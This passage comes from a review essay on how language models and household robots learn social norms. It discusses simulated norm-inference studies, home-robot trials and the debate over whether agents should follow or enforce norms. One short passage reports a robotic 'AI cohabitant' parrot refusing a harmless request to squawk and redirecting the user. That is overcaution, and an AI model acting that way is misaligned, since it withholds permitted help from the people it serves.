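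People reached 88 per cent, but this figure is easy to misread. Fifty people tried two norms each, and the researchers tested 25 of the norms, so about four people attempted each one. The 88 per cent is the average of the best performance on each norm. Suppose that every attempt simply succeeds or fails, and that each has a 41 per cent chance of success. The probability that at least one of four people succeeds is then

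1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88.

A typical person could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues use the figure only to show that people can solve the tasks, and it isn't evidence that people are better at them.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

Over the first 50 steps, the stronger models' guesses became much more accurate, but they then stopped improving well short of the right answer. The models were still getting evidence, because they kept breaking the norm and receiving red crosses.

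Li and colleagues then found that the model's guesses improved most when it had just broken the norm itself, less when it had seen another agent break it, and hardly at all when it had seen others comply.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had concluded by step 40 that nobody may move within six squares of an agent from another colour group. By step 96, the other agents had made 173 such moves without receiving a cross for any of them. The model did not revise its conclusion until it received a cross itself.

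A Bayesian learner like the ones in earlier sections would have dropped the idea long before. Suppose that only one violation in ten draws a cross. Each unpunished move then multiplies the odds of the supposed norm by 0.9, and 173 of them multiply the odds by

0.9¹⁷³ ≈ 0.000000012,

which makes the norm about 80 million times less likely relative to the alternative. In the café, where every violation draws a cross, a single unpunished move should have been enough.

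The set-up may explain some of this. The model could see every agent's crosses in the picture for the current step, but its written notes on the last ten steps included only its own crosses. For the other agents, the notes listed positions but not punishments. The model also lost 20 points for each violation of its own, twice the reward for reaching a goal. The test is worth repeating with every agent's sanctions in the notes, to see how much of the difference remains.

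Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. These are self-reports, but one would hope a new flatmate would learn this way. A robot that learns mainly from its own mistakes would have to run a late wash, take Ruth's knife and knock on a closed door before it understood these norms. It would learn little from the morning when Ines was short with Dev. If the residents were also too polite to complain about a robot, it might never learn the norms.

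Training helped only slightly. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. In different versions of the training, the model practised picking the norm from a list, choosing a permitted move, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, or both choosing and judging moves.

The model got much better at the exercises. For example, its accuracy in judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4 per cent, close to chance, to 79.9 per cent. But when it entered a community with an unfamiliar norm, the same training left its joint success at zero. The combined training did best, succeeding in 7 of 51 episodes (13.7 per cent). The training and test norms came from a single family, so a model tested on one shape of queue had already practised with others.

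After training, the model still hardly revised its guesses when shown what happened to other agents. It could judge a move when asked, but it didn't use those judgements to infer the norm. The researchers trained only one small model, so the result is little evidence of what similar practice could do for a much larger one.

### When the only sanction is silence

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues test a newcomer that gets no explicit signal, such as a red cross, when it breaks a norm. The newcomer is a small language model, Gemma-3 4B, which answers difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by debating them with two established members of a group. The group has a hidden norm about how to write messages. If the newcomer's message breaks it, the others reply "No response." and don't share their reasoning.

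The 48 norms include using a lightning-bolt emoji, writing fewer than 30 words, and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". The newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more over a series of 50 questions.

In the simplest setup, the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates, including the others' messages. It almost never picked up the norm, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent because the others wouldn't share their reasoning.

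The researchers then added a *normative module*, a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- *Direct Edit* rewrites the message to match the style of past conversations, without ever saying what the norm is.
- *Infer + Edit* first describes the norm in a sentence or two and then edits the message to fit.
- *Contrastive* compares messages from established members with the newcomer's rejected ones and looks for the difference.
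- *Theory of Mind* keeps a running estimate of what each member believes the norm to be and how strongly that member enforces it.

All four designs could help a great deal, but the results depended heavily on which model did the editing. The newcomer followed the norm 68.5 per cent of the time on average with Gemma 4 31B, and about 35 per cent with Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit, which never tries to identify the norm, was the most successful design, at 61.4 per cent. Infer + Edit ranged from 5.9 per cent with Qwen3 8B to 63.3 per cent with Gemma 4 31B, probably because a wrong description makes every later message worse.

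Part of the modules' benefit may come from instructions about what to look for, so the results don't establish that models need a special component for norms. Three of the modules had instructions to look for a norm or convention, and Direct Edit had instructions to imitate. The memory-only newcomer's instructions didn't mention norms, only finding constructive ways to restart the conversation if the others were unwilling to engage. *NormGym* gives models a similar advantage by instructing them to infer the group's norm.

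The memory-only newcomer is therefore most like a robot in the flat. Nobody will tell the robot that Ines's silence at breakfast has to do with a norm, so the robot first has to suspect that one exists.

Some of the low scores may not reflect a failure to learn. Newcomers included a required tick symbol 79.0 per cent of the time but used the word "true" exactly twice only 5.9 per cent of the time. A model could have learned the second norm but miscounted. Other differences have nothing to do with how hard a norm is. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62.0 per cent of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 1.6 per cent of the time when that was the norm.

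### Copying what nobody requires

People in real communities do many things that no norm requires. To imitate this, Wynn and colleagues gave the established members personal quirks, such as adding a star or using the word "side". The group didn't punish anyone for leaving these out. A newcomer that understood the norm would adopt it and ignore the quirks.

Instead, the newcomers that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. In one group, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified this norm, but also inferred that every message needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Contrastive and Theory of Mind designs, which take sanctions into account, copied quirks somewhat less than the others, but still often.

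In many cases, the newcomers copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. This is less striking because the researchers counted a message as over-imitation if it contained any quirk. A newcomer that included each feature of the group's messages at random half the time would follow the norm in 50 per cent of its messages, but would copy at least one of three quirks in 87.5 per cent of them (1 − 0.5³). The written descriptions are better evidence of over-imitation, because they list the norm and the quirks together as if they were equally binding.

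The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the established members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out the reasoning in twelve numbered steps, so that copying a quirk would use up much of a message. They told the newcomer and its module about the limit. A newcomer as selective as the preschoolers that Keupp and colleagues tested would drop the quirks and keep the norm.

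Both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply with nearly all the designs. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the editing models, both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying and used up their words. This is plausible, but they infer it from the falling scores. Some newcomers may also have lost track of the norm because a single emoji is harder to spot in a conversation full of sonnets.

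### Two results about imitation that seem to conflict

Li and colleagues also tested whether models copy irrelevant behaviour, and found little of it. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. The model still succeeded every time with six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse with the other two, both about forbidden doors. In one, it interpreted the pauses as queueing and giving way, and missed the norm about the door.

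| | *NormGym* | *Reading the Room* |
|---|---|---|
| Model that infers the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano |
| Norms | Eight that the model had already mastered | Drawn from a list of 48 |
| Irrelevant behaviour | One habit, shared by all the other agents | Quirks of individual members, from the same list as the norms |
| Sanction | A red cross over any offender | "No response." to the newcomer |
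| What counts as copying | Lower success, or naming the habit as the norm | Any quirk in a message |

One obvious difference between the tests is that GPT-5.6 Sol is much more capable than the models Wynn and colleagues used for most of theirs. Testing it on norms it had already mastered made the task easier still. But within *Reading the Room*, the newcomers that followed norms better also copied more, so over-imitation may not disappear as models improve.

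The tasks also differ. Pausing takes time in the café, whereas adding a star to a message has no drawback. The quirks were also much harder to spot, since each could have been a norm in another group. Direct Edit had instructions to match the style of the conversations, so it is not surprising that it copied the stars.

The success rate doesn't detect harmless copying. Where the others' habit was to pause, GPT-5.6 Sol could have paused just as often and still succeeded, as long as it reached its goals in time. In the main test, Li and colleagues also broke the models' final guesses into separate rules and found many that the community didn't have. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 stated, 43 per cent were unsupported additions. In one case it described a bent queue correctly, then added an exit route and areas to keep out of. These additions weren't necessarily copied from anyone, but the result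 resembles the lightning bolt with its star and its "velmish", because in both studies a model can identify the real norm and still add others that don't exist.

The signals probably explain most of the remaining difference between the two studies. GPT-5.6 Sol moves around the café itself, so it can keep walking where the others pause and find that no cross appears. These models do use such evidence from their own experience. In *Reading the Room*, the newcomer could have ruled out a quirk by noticing that one member left it out and still got replies. That evidence comes from someone else's unpunished behaviour, like the 173 moves that GPT-5.6 Sol ignored. If so, both studies found the same weakness, and the test with the pauses happened not to depend on it.

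Researchers could easily test this explanation by giving the café habit to only half of the agents and letting the newcomer watch without moving. If the explanation is right, the models should copy more.

In the flat, Tomas rinses every plate three times, while Ines rinses hers once and nobody minds. A good observer could tell within a few evenings that the extra rinses are Tomas's own habit. A robot with this weakness would keep rinsing three times until it happened to skip a rinse itself and nobody complained.

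### What these communities leave out

Claude Opus 5 learned about half of the arbitrary norms from 200 steps of experience. But none of the three studies shows whether a model can learn a norm as a convention. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the norms in their study never change, that sanctions are public and immediate, and that the other agents follow a script.

The norms in these tests never change, so a fixed rule is always good enough. The model can't revise its guess during the tests in *NormGym*, so by then it is following a rule in the same sense as the frozen classifiers in the section on norm inference. Models also never move from a café where people leave by the left door to one where they leave by the right, which would show whether they realise that both arrangements work. Arbitrary norms have no purpose, so they can't be used to test whether a model makes sensible exceptions.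 The norms in *NormAct* do have purposes, but the paper includes no scenes where a norm's purpose is missing.

When sanctions are public and immediate, a model doesn't have to work out what a reaction is about, but the robot does when Ines is short with Dev at breakfast. The silence in *Reading the Room* is more lifelike because it doesn't reveal the norm, though it still follows every violation. Each community in *NormGym* also has only one norm, while the robot has to sort out at least four in its first weeks.

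The established agents are scripted, which matters most for the difference between rules and conventions. They follow the norms whatever the newcomer does. Some norms depend on what other agents are doing, such as one against entering a certain area while another agent is in it, but none depends on whether the others comply. A newcomer therefore never has to predict whether a norm would survive if others stopped following it. It also cannot punish anyone, so apart from the exercise in judging other agents' moves, the tests show little about participation.

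A small change to the café experiment would test this. Suppose the newcomer has learned the norm that nobody leaves by the left door, and then most of the other agents start using it. Each of them would still receive a red cross in one version of the experiment, but not in the other.

A model that has stored a rule will avoid the left door in both versions, while one that copies the majority will use it in both. A model that tracks both what people do and what they disapprove of will predict a crowd at the left door in either version, but will use that door only once the crosses have stopped.

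## Studies of robots and assistants in homes

Unlike the simulated café, a real home has residents who react to one another as well as to the newcomer, don't follow a script, and change their habits for reasons of their own. But researchers and companies that put robots into homes mostly want to know whether the robots can do the chores and whether people like having them around.

### What home robots can do in late 2026

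Home robots have improved much faster than some roboticists expected. In September 2025, Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, posted challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a round doorknob. Robots beat the challenges within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

In September 2026, Brett Adcock (2026), founder of the robot maker Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid robots do chores there without any new training. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Robots with the same hardware but no prior training on a large collection of recorded human behaviour completed 9 per cent.

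According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys into a basket, make a bed or fold towels, and a trial counted as a success only if it finished the whole chore without anyone stepping in for safety. The robot had practised all three chores elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it. If the chores were equally hard and success on each were independent of the others, it would complete all three on the first try in about 18 per cent of homes (0.56³). 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry dispute that the model generalises at all.

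None of this measures household norms. Figure defined a made bed as one with the pillows and the corners of the duvet in the top third and everything flat, but a household might want its beds left open to air. In a home with children, some of the toys on the floor might belong to a game that will continue the next day, and a robot that put all 15 in the basket would pass Figure's test but disrupt the game.

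### Learning where things go

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues pointed out that the state of a room is evidence of what people want, because they have been living in it. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of a busy room, people must have been walking around it, so they probably care about it. The researchers' algorithm infers which preferences would have made the room's present state likely, given what a person could have done beforehand. They tested it in small simulated worlds.

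For *My House, My Rules* (2021), Ivan Kapelyukh and Edward Johns had 75 people arrange objects in a simulator. A neural network condensed each person's arrangements into a short list of numbers, then used those numbers to place new objects the way that person would. For *TidyBot* (2023), Jimmy Wu and colleagues gave a language model a few examples of where a person keeps things and had it write general rules, such as "light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes go in the closet". The rules gave the right place for 91.2 per cent of new objects in a benchmark, and a real robot using them put away 85.0 per cent of the objects in its tests.

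These systems learn one person's preferences, which is not enough for four people who share a kitchen. Suppose Ines prefers to keep the mugs by the kettle and Tomas prefers the shelf over the sink. Neither feels strongly about it, but both want everyone to keep the mugs in the same place. Where the mugs go is then a convention in Lewis's sense. If everyone uses the shelf over the sink, the robot should too, even though it has learned that Ines prefers the spot by the kettle. If it put each mug where its last user preferred, the mugs would end up in different places and everyone would have to search for them.

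### Learning whose things they are

Ownership involves at least two people, so it comes closer to a norm. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a system that learns from being corrected. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and somebody says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot should learn that the mug belongs to Casey, that it may not pick up the mug, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

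The system separately stores the probability that each object belongs to each person, a list of what it may do with particular objects, and general rules such as "do not throw away anything that somebody owns". When a person forbids an action, the system searches for a rule that covers the case without covering many actions that people have allowed. When a person allows something that a rule forbids, the system narrows the rule.

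The system can also reason backwards from a correction to an owner. Suppose the robot knows that it may not pick up Ruth's things, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain knife is hers. It also has a rule against picking up wet things, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the knife is wet. The probability that at least one of the rules applies is

1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37.

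If Tomas then stops the robot from picking up the knife, the probability that it is Ruth's rises to 0.3 / 0.37, or about 81 per cent. Without any rule about ownership, the robot would learn nothing about whose knife it is from the correction.

Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, who owned five blocks each. They compared it with a robot that assumes everything is allowed, which was right 58.3 per cent of the time. When the system knew who owned what and had heard what it could do with every block, its rules were right 99.5 per cent of the time. When it was unsure who owned what and had heard permissions for only a quarter of the blocks, its rules were right 76.1 per cent of the time.

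In another test, the system had to throw away all the blocks except those protected by rules it did not know, and people corrected each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When the task was to collect the blocks instead, it again made 6.3 mistakes, but the other robot would have made only 8.75, so learning helped much less.

The researchers also ran the system on a real robot, Baxter. When one user stopped Baxter from throwing away a red object by saying the object was his, Baxter left his other red objects alone too. It later refused a second user's request to throw one of them away, but complied when the second user claimed to be the object's only owner. The system gives a spoken claim precedence over what it has seen, so Dev could get Ruth's knife from such a robot by saying the knife was his. A flatmate who had watched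 Ruth use it for a year would probably question that claim.

The system learns norms only for the robot's own actions. It could refuse to fetch Ruth's knife, but it can't represent that Dev shouldn't take it either, so it can't learn from watching the residents respect one another's things. Tan and colleagues left borrowing to later work. The 2026 study *EgoAsk* also separates ownership from norms, but its robot also learns by being taught.

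The rules also don't depend on what the residents do, so if all four began using each other's knives freely, this robot would keep refusing until somebody gave it permission.

### Asking what is allowed

A robot can also ask about norms directly. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, drove the robot Pepper to ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper looked around for 20 seconds, guessed what kind of place it was in and asked the experimenter to confirm. It guessed correctly in eight of the ten.

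Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about which of six actions, such as talking loudly or walking around, it was allowed to do there. It stored each answer as a pair of numbers. The first number measures how strongly the evidence supports permission, and the second measures how far the evidence leaves permission possible. A single yes gives [1, 1], and a single no gives [0, 0]. The experimenter told Pepper that it could not talk quietly in the first library but could in the second, so Pepper's entry for quiet talk in libraries became [0, 0.5].

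Pepper asked three questions in each of ten places, for a total of 30. Its final table has entries for 24 combinations of place and action, so it must have asked six questions twice, in two places of the same kind. Six entries record conflicting answers, so Pepper got opposite answers every time it asked the same question in two similar places.

These answers are weak evidence about real libraries, because the experimenter typed them in, based on earlier studies. But they expose a weakness in the method. Each library could have had a definite norm, yet Pepper merged the two and became uncertain about libraries in general. If it had stored each building's answers separately, it would have been right in both. A home robot with the same design would be unsure what a shut door means in flats generally after living in one where people signalled with doors and another where they signalled with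 socks. The partial pooling that Hawkins and colleagues describe, applied to homes instead of partners, would avoid this.

Pepper didn't infer anything from people's behaviour. It also didn't act on what it had learned, which Ayub and Wagner left for later work. *Mind Your Manners!*, also from 2020, relied on strangers' opinions instead. In that study, 15 people rated how appropriate various robot actions would be in generated domestic scenes. The ratings for vacuuming, mopping and carrying large objects depended on how far the robot was from the nearest group of people. Like other surveys of strangers, this gives only a first guess about Ines.

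### Four days with eight families

The most informative recent study in real homes is *Designing Robots for Families* (Xu, Michaelis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers visited ten families with children, asked each to choose about five routines from a set of 20 cards, and planned with them how a robot could help by giving reminders. Eight of the families then kept the robot, a wheeled Temi with a screen for a face, for four days.

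Each reminder had four conditions: a time range, a place, a family member and something going on in the room. One family planned for the robot to check in the evening whether two children were doing their homework together and, if so, ask whether they would rather work separately. At the right time, the robot drove to the dining table and took a picture. If a simple program detected people in it, the robot sent the picture to a language model, GPT-4.1, to check what they were doing before it spoke. The homework reminder worked well at least once, when the robot found the children grumpy and arguing over their work and suggested that they split up.

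Every item in such a plan is a rule, even if it has four conditions. The robot didn't have to find out any of the families' norms, because the families had told the researchers what it should do.

The robot gave 77 reminders, not counting any that came up in conversation. That is about 2.4 per home per day, though one family got 25 and another got two. It made several mistakes:

- In one home, it gave the daughter a reminder meant for her mother.
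- In another, a closed door led it to overestimate the mess in a playroom, so it reminded a girl to tidy a room that was already quite tidy.
- It reminded a boy about his screen time while he and a friend were reading a book.

These are mainly errors of perception. The robot would have avoided them with better vision and the same plan, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.1.

Five of the eight families departed from their routines within the four days, and better vision would have helped the robot less in those cases. One family moved dinner to the patio for several nights, where the robot had trouble reminding anyone to put their phones away. Another family's daughter fell ill, which changed her mornings and bedtimes and reduced her violin practice. A person who understood the purpose of these arrangements would expect phones to stay off the patio table too, and wouldn't remind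 a sick child to practise. These changes happened to be good tests of handling exceptions, but the robot only had a schedule, so there was no such ability to score.

One boy usually used his iPad in the living room, but during the study he mostly used it upstairs in his own room. His parent suspected that he was avoiding the robot's reminders. A robot that judged its success by the iPad use it saw would have recorded an improvement. Norm inference has the same problem, because people who know they are being watched may move the forbidden behaviour out of view. If Dev washed his kit at a launderette for a month after a complaint, the robot could not tell whether he had accepted the norm or was just avoiding Ines.

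The children also understood that sanctions came from their parents. One said the reminders didn't motivate him much because the robot wouldn't hit him, "unless it tells my parents". Another told the robot to shut up when it said it was bedtime. Even so, families generally said children took reminders better from the robot than from a parent, and several parents were glad to stop nagging. That could be a novelty effect, and the families thought four days was too short to judge.

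It is also unclear whose norms the robot was supporting. Sixteen of the 20 cards concerned children's routines, and most of the reminders were for the children. Parents and children chose and planned them together, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their report underrepresents the children's views. During an argument with her son about helping with dinner, one mother jokingly asked the robot what it thought about family cooperation, and it gave a short speech in her favour. The flat has no parents, so no resident has the authority to write the plan for the other three.

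The families were mostly white, had above-average incomes and lived near one university campus. Four of them lost time with the robot because it failed to dock and its battery ran out, and in a fifth home it never left its charger. The study is good evidence of how quickly a fixed plan runs into problems, but weak evidence of how well a robot could fit into a family.

### When one value conflicts with another

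Residents often want different things from a robot at the same moment. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built a benchmark of 8,707 household scenes to test how models choose in such cases. Each scene has a computer-generated picture from the robot's viewpoint, a description of the robot's task and several possible next actions, each serving a different value. In one scene, a woman is crouching in tears in a hallway where water has spilled, and the robot can clean the floor or try to comfort her.

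The researchers tested ten models that roboticists use. When free to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and rarely chose the action that protected privacy. This default is worrying in a flat where the residents understand a closed door to mean that others shouldn't knock.

The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When a model already favoured that value in the scene, it chose a correct action between 65 and 80 per cent of the time. When the model had favoured a different value, it chose correctly between 13 and 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random choice. A model that repeated its earlier choice would have scored zero in the second case, so the instruction probably had some effect, but not enough to be useful.

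This seems to contradict the Seollal test in the first section, where models that followed a family's customs almost always followed the reversed customs too. One difference is that a custom names the action, such as letting the children eat first, while "put privacy first" leaves the model to work out which action that means. This explains only part of the failure, because even when a model could correctly identify the value behind an action, it chose correctly in only 16 to 29 per cent of the conflicting cases. The models' size probably matters more. Most of the ten have 2 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the results may not apply to those.

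Training also largely fixed the problem. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on part of the benchmark, its score on conflicting cases in scenes it hadn't seen rose from 18.0 to 77.8 per cent. A robot maker could therefore train a small model to act on a value that the residents have stated, though the model would still have to be told which value.

The benchmark is less informative about arrangements among residents. Only one person appears in 60.9 per cent of the pictures, and two or more in 37.1 per cent. Language models wrote the reactions of the people each action would affect, so no real household judged whether an action was right. The scenes also have almost no shared history. Ruth and Dev may both value quiet and clean clothes. A robot that ranked those values perfectly could still misjudge whether Dev may run the machine tonight, because that depends on what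 the four of them have come to expect.

### Residents who didn't choose the robot

One resident usually owns a household robot, and the others have to live with it. If Ines buys the robot, she will probably set it up and correct it most often. A robot that learns from corrections would then mistake many of her preferences for the flat's norms.

In *Understanding Social Appropriateness Perceptions in Secondary Users of Domestic Robots*, Ruddy and colleagues (2026) studied secondary users, whom they define as people who use a robot every day without being its expected owners. They held a design workshop with 90 students from Mexico. The students' judgements of what a robot may do depended on the context, people's roles and relationships, and individual boundaries. The researchers conclude that owners and other users can differ in what they consider appropriate, and they recommend that designers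 treat appropriateness as a matter of degree.

A single graded score would still hide a disagreement like the one over the dishwasher, so the robot also needs to know who gave which answer. A workshop can also show only what people expect to mind. Dev may expect to hate having a robot in the hall at night but stop noticing it within a week, or he may expect not to mind it and end up hating it.

In *The Stochastic Parrot*, Chang, Kuang and Coelho propose dropping the idea of a robot that serves an owner. They built a furry robotic parrot that can sit on a desk or a shoulder, and call it an *AI cohabitant*, more like a roommate or a smart pet than an assistant. It runs on a language model, can take pictures and store memories, and doesn't always obey. When somebody asked it to squawk 100 times very fast, it refused and suggested focusing on something more important.

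This idea is appealing because a roommate takes part in a home's conventions instead of just carrying out instructions. So far, the evidence is an informal session with seven people. The parrot did not live with any of them, and Chang and colleagues didn't test whether it learned any norms. It refused to squawk because of the character its designers had written for it, not because the people in the room would mind the noise.

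### What a longer study would need

None of these studies kept a learning robot in a shared home long enough for an arrangement to change, and none measured whether a robot had noticed such a change. *Robots in the Wild*, an older study, shows that long stays are possible, although its Roomba vacuum cleaners could not learn a household's norms. Researchers gave them to 30 households and followed the households for six months, making 149 home visits. One problem was finding out about routines that residents were no longer conscious of, and the same problem makes unstated norms hard to study.

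Short studies are likely to miss lasting changes to a home's arrangements. Xu and colleagues had a robot in each of eight homes for four days, or 32 days in all. If a home makes one lasting change every six months, a rough calculation gives about 0.18 expected changes in that time and a 16 per cent chance of seeing any. Studying thirty homes for six months would give about 30 changes.

Temporary departures are far more common than lasting changes. Five of the eight families had at least one during those 32 days. At that rate, a home would have about 28 in six months for each lasting change. A robot that updated its model of the household whenever something unusual happened would nearly always be wrong, while one that never updated it would miss lasting changes such as a new baby. Longer studies could replace these guesses with measured rates, which a Bayesian learner needs to decide how much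 evidence of change is enough.

Researchers would also have to measure the norms separately from the robot's beliefs about them. Every week, they could privately ask each resident Bicchieri's questions. The robot would first predict the answers, the number of late washes, and whether anyone would object.

The average accuracy of those predictions would be misleading. If the laundry arrangement changes once in 26 weeks, a robot that always predicts the same as last week will be right in 25 of them, or 96 per cent. The researchers should therefore look mainly at the weeks around a change, and at temporary departures that look like changes. During the week when Ines's baby comes home, they would check whether the robot predicts quiet at eight in the evening before it has seen anyone keep quiet then.

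## Whether an agent should follow, enforce or change the norms it infers

A robot that expected a quiet evening on the day Ines's baby came home would have learned a lot about the residents. It would still have to decide whether to follow their norms, whether to object when someone else breaks one, and what to do about a norm that treats a resident badly.

### The case for taking part

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want artificial agents to recognise a community's norms, comply with them and help enforce them. This depends on what they call *normative competence*, the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them and adjust one's conduct.

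The usual alternative is to train an agent to match judgements collected from people or principles written by a developer. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell think this can't be enough, partly because instructions are always incomplete. If Ines tells the robot to keep the kitchen clean, she hasn't said whether Dev's sourdough starter, a jar of bubbling grey paste, counts as dirt. People fill such gaps by relying on shared norms, but those have gaps too, and a group keeps revising them. Nobody can supply these norms in advance, so an agent has to infer them when it acts.

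In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, Hadfield (2025) makes the same case with an example of colleagues discussing whether it was okay for one of them to leave the milk out in the kitchen. Hadfield claims that a person dropped into any human community could work out its norms without a list. Claude Opus 5, which learned about half of the hidden norms in the simulated café, can't yet do this reliably.

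The essay also separates competence from *compliance*, which means following the norms even when nobody would notice a breach. A robot that used Ruth's knife only while she was at work, and always put it back, would be competent but not compliant. The essay proposes measuring compliance by *sanction regret*, roughly how many more sanctionable things an agent does than members of the group normally do. If a resident breaks two norms in a typical month and the robot breaks nine, its regret for the month is seven, even if nobody saw the robot's breaches.

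The argument for enforcement is that people keep to norms partly because others react when they don't. If artificial agents take over many of the dealings between people and never react, people have less reason to keep to the norms. Dev used to have to take Ruth's knife in front of Tomas, who would frown. If he can send a robot that fetches anything, he avoids the frown. The essay's example of enforcement is refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. The equivalent in the flat is fairly mild, since the robot can decline to fetch the knife without scolding Dev.

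This argument is stronger for markets than for homes. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell are mainly concerned with agents that choose suppliers or hire staff, in numbers large enough to affect a society. Four people who share a kitchen can enforce their own norms, and they lose little if one robot does not help enforce them, unless that robot does most of the fetching and cleaning.

### When the norm is a bad one

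In a flat shared by four people, Dev does most of the washing-up because he isn't on the lease and can't risk annoying anyone. The other three are content, and nobody breaks the pattern. A robot could correctly infer that his flatmates expect him to wash up, but if it then reminded him about the plates, it would be helping them take advantage of him.

Majority approval shows that a norm exists, but doesn't make it fair. The robot could ask instead what the residents would accept if they talked it over as equals. This standard is better than a vote and more usable than unanimity, which would let any resident veto any norm. But the residents haven't had that conversation, and Dev may not speak freely if they do, so the robot would have to guess the result. Some protections therefore have to hold whatever the household thinks. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell allow for this when they point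 out that American law lets religious groups shun their members but not physically abuse children. Their approach still needs some fixed values that household norms can't override.

Enforcing a norm for somebody's own good is a separate problem. A manufacturer could make the robot ignore any request containing a swear word, even though nobody in the flat minds swearing. The robot would avoid this mistake if it learned its norms from the residents, but residents can be paternalistic too. If three of them asked it to stop bringing Tomas crisps, it should refuse, because what he eats is his own business. More generally, the robot could enforce only norms about how people affect one another.

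A robot can also wrongly assume that everyone follows one group's norms. Suppose it has learned that pans are shared, and it fries bacon in the pan that Oskar, the new tenant, keeps for halal food. This robot fails the alternatives test. If it had learned that other households do things differently, it would ask before using an unfamiliar pan that hung on a separate hook.

Sometimes people follow a pattern that they have rejected. All four residents say that housework should be shared equally, but Ines still cleans the bathroom because she always has. If the robot has learned to alert only Ines, it makes the old pattern easier to continue. It would do better to store what the residents say they want alongside what they do, and to tell all four when the bathroom is dirty, though some of them will find that annoying. The robot's compliance can also sustain a norm that everyone privately dislikes,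 as in the flat where each resident wrongly believed that the others minded late washing.

Outdated norms are hard to deal with because the first sign that a norm is ending looks just like a breach. Many people stopped shaking hands within weeks in 2020, but refusing a handshake the year before would have seemed rude. Continual updating helps, though a robot can still abandon a norm too late or too soon. When it is unsure whether a norm still holds, it can limit the harm by following the norm without enforcing it. For example, it can keep washing early to respect the quiet hour, which takes little effort, and stop objecting when others don't.

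There is no complete answer to the worry that the robot's presence will change the norms. Suppose the residents start leaving their bedroom doors ajar so that the robot can collect the laundry. After a few months, Ruth has to shut her door firmly and hang up a note to be left alone. The robot followed every norm it found, yet the position of her door no longer signals what it used to. A robot that ignored norms would have had the same effect, so this isn't an argument for ignoring them, but the residents may reasonably wish they had never let the robot in.

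Another objection is that norms are the wrong thing to teach, because an agent that doesn't understand their purpose will follow the wording and miss the point. Told not to start a wash after ten, it will start one at 9.59 that runs until half past midnight. Defenders of norm learning reply that an agent can do better than follow the wording. It can also follow the terms that everybody takes for granted, which would rule out the 9.59 wash. At best, it understands the norm's purpose well enough to suggest a revision, while leaving the decision to the people concerned. Where the terms are unclear, it can consider several interpretations and ask which one is meant.

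The critics can answer that the agent then depends entirely on understanding people's purposes, so it might as well learn human values directly. They can add that norms are made for people and depend on human limits. For example, "first come, first served" is a fair way for four people who sleep and go to work to share a washing machine, but not if one of them has a robot that can wait by the machine all night.

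The dispute is partly about terminology, since both sides want an agent that understands why the residents care. But in practice, learning what four people expect of one another about a washing machine is a smaller task than learning everything each of them values, and the residents can more easily check whether the robot has learned it correctly.

### How a robot's words change what people accept

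Robots can weaken a norm just by asking a clarifying question. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people videos of the robot Pepper in a laboratory with two computers. In one version, a man asked Pepper to inspect the computer, and Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the one on the right. In the other, Pepper asked the same question after he told it to knock the computer over. Before and after watching, people rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock a computer over. The ratings rose more in the second group, by about one standard deviation, and so did people's estimates of how permissible the robot would think it.

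The researchers attribute the effect to Pepper's question, because asking for details, such as which computer to knock over, implies a willingness to do it. But the man's request alone could have had the same effect, since only the second group heard anyone suggest knocking over a computer.

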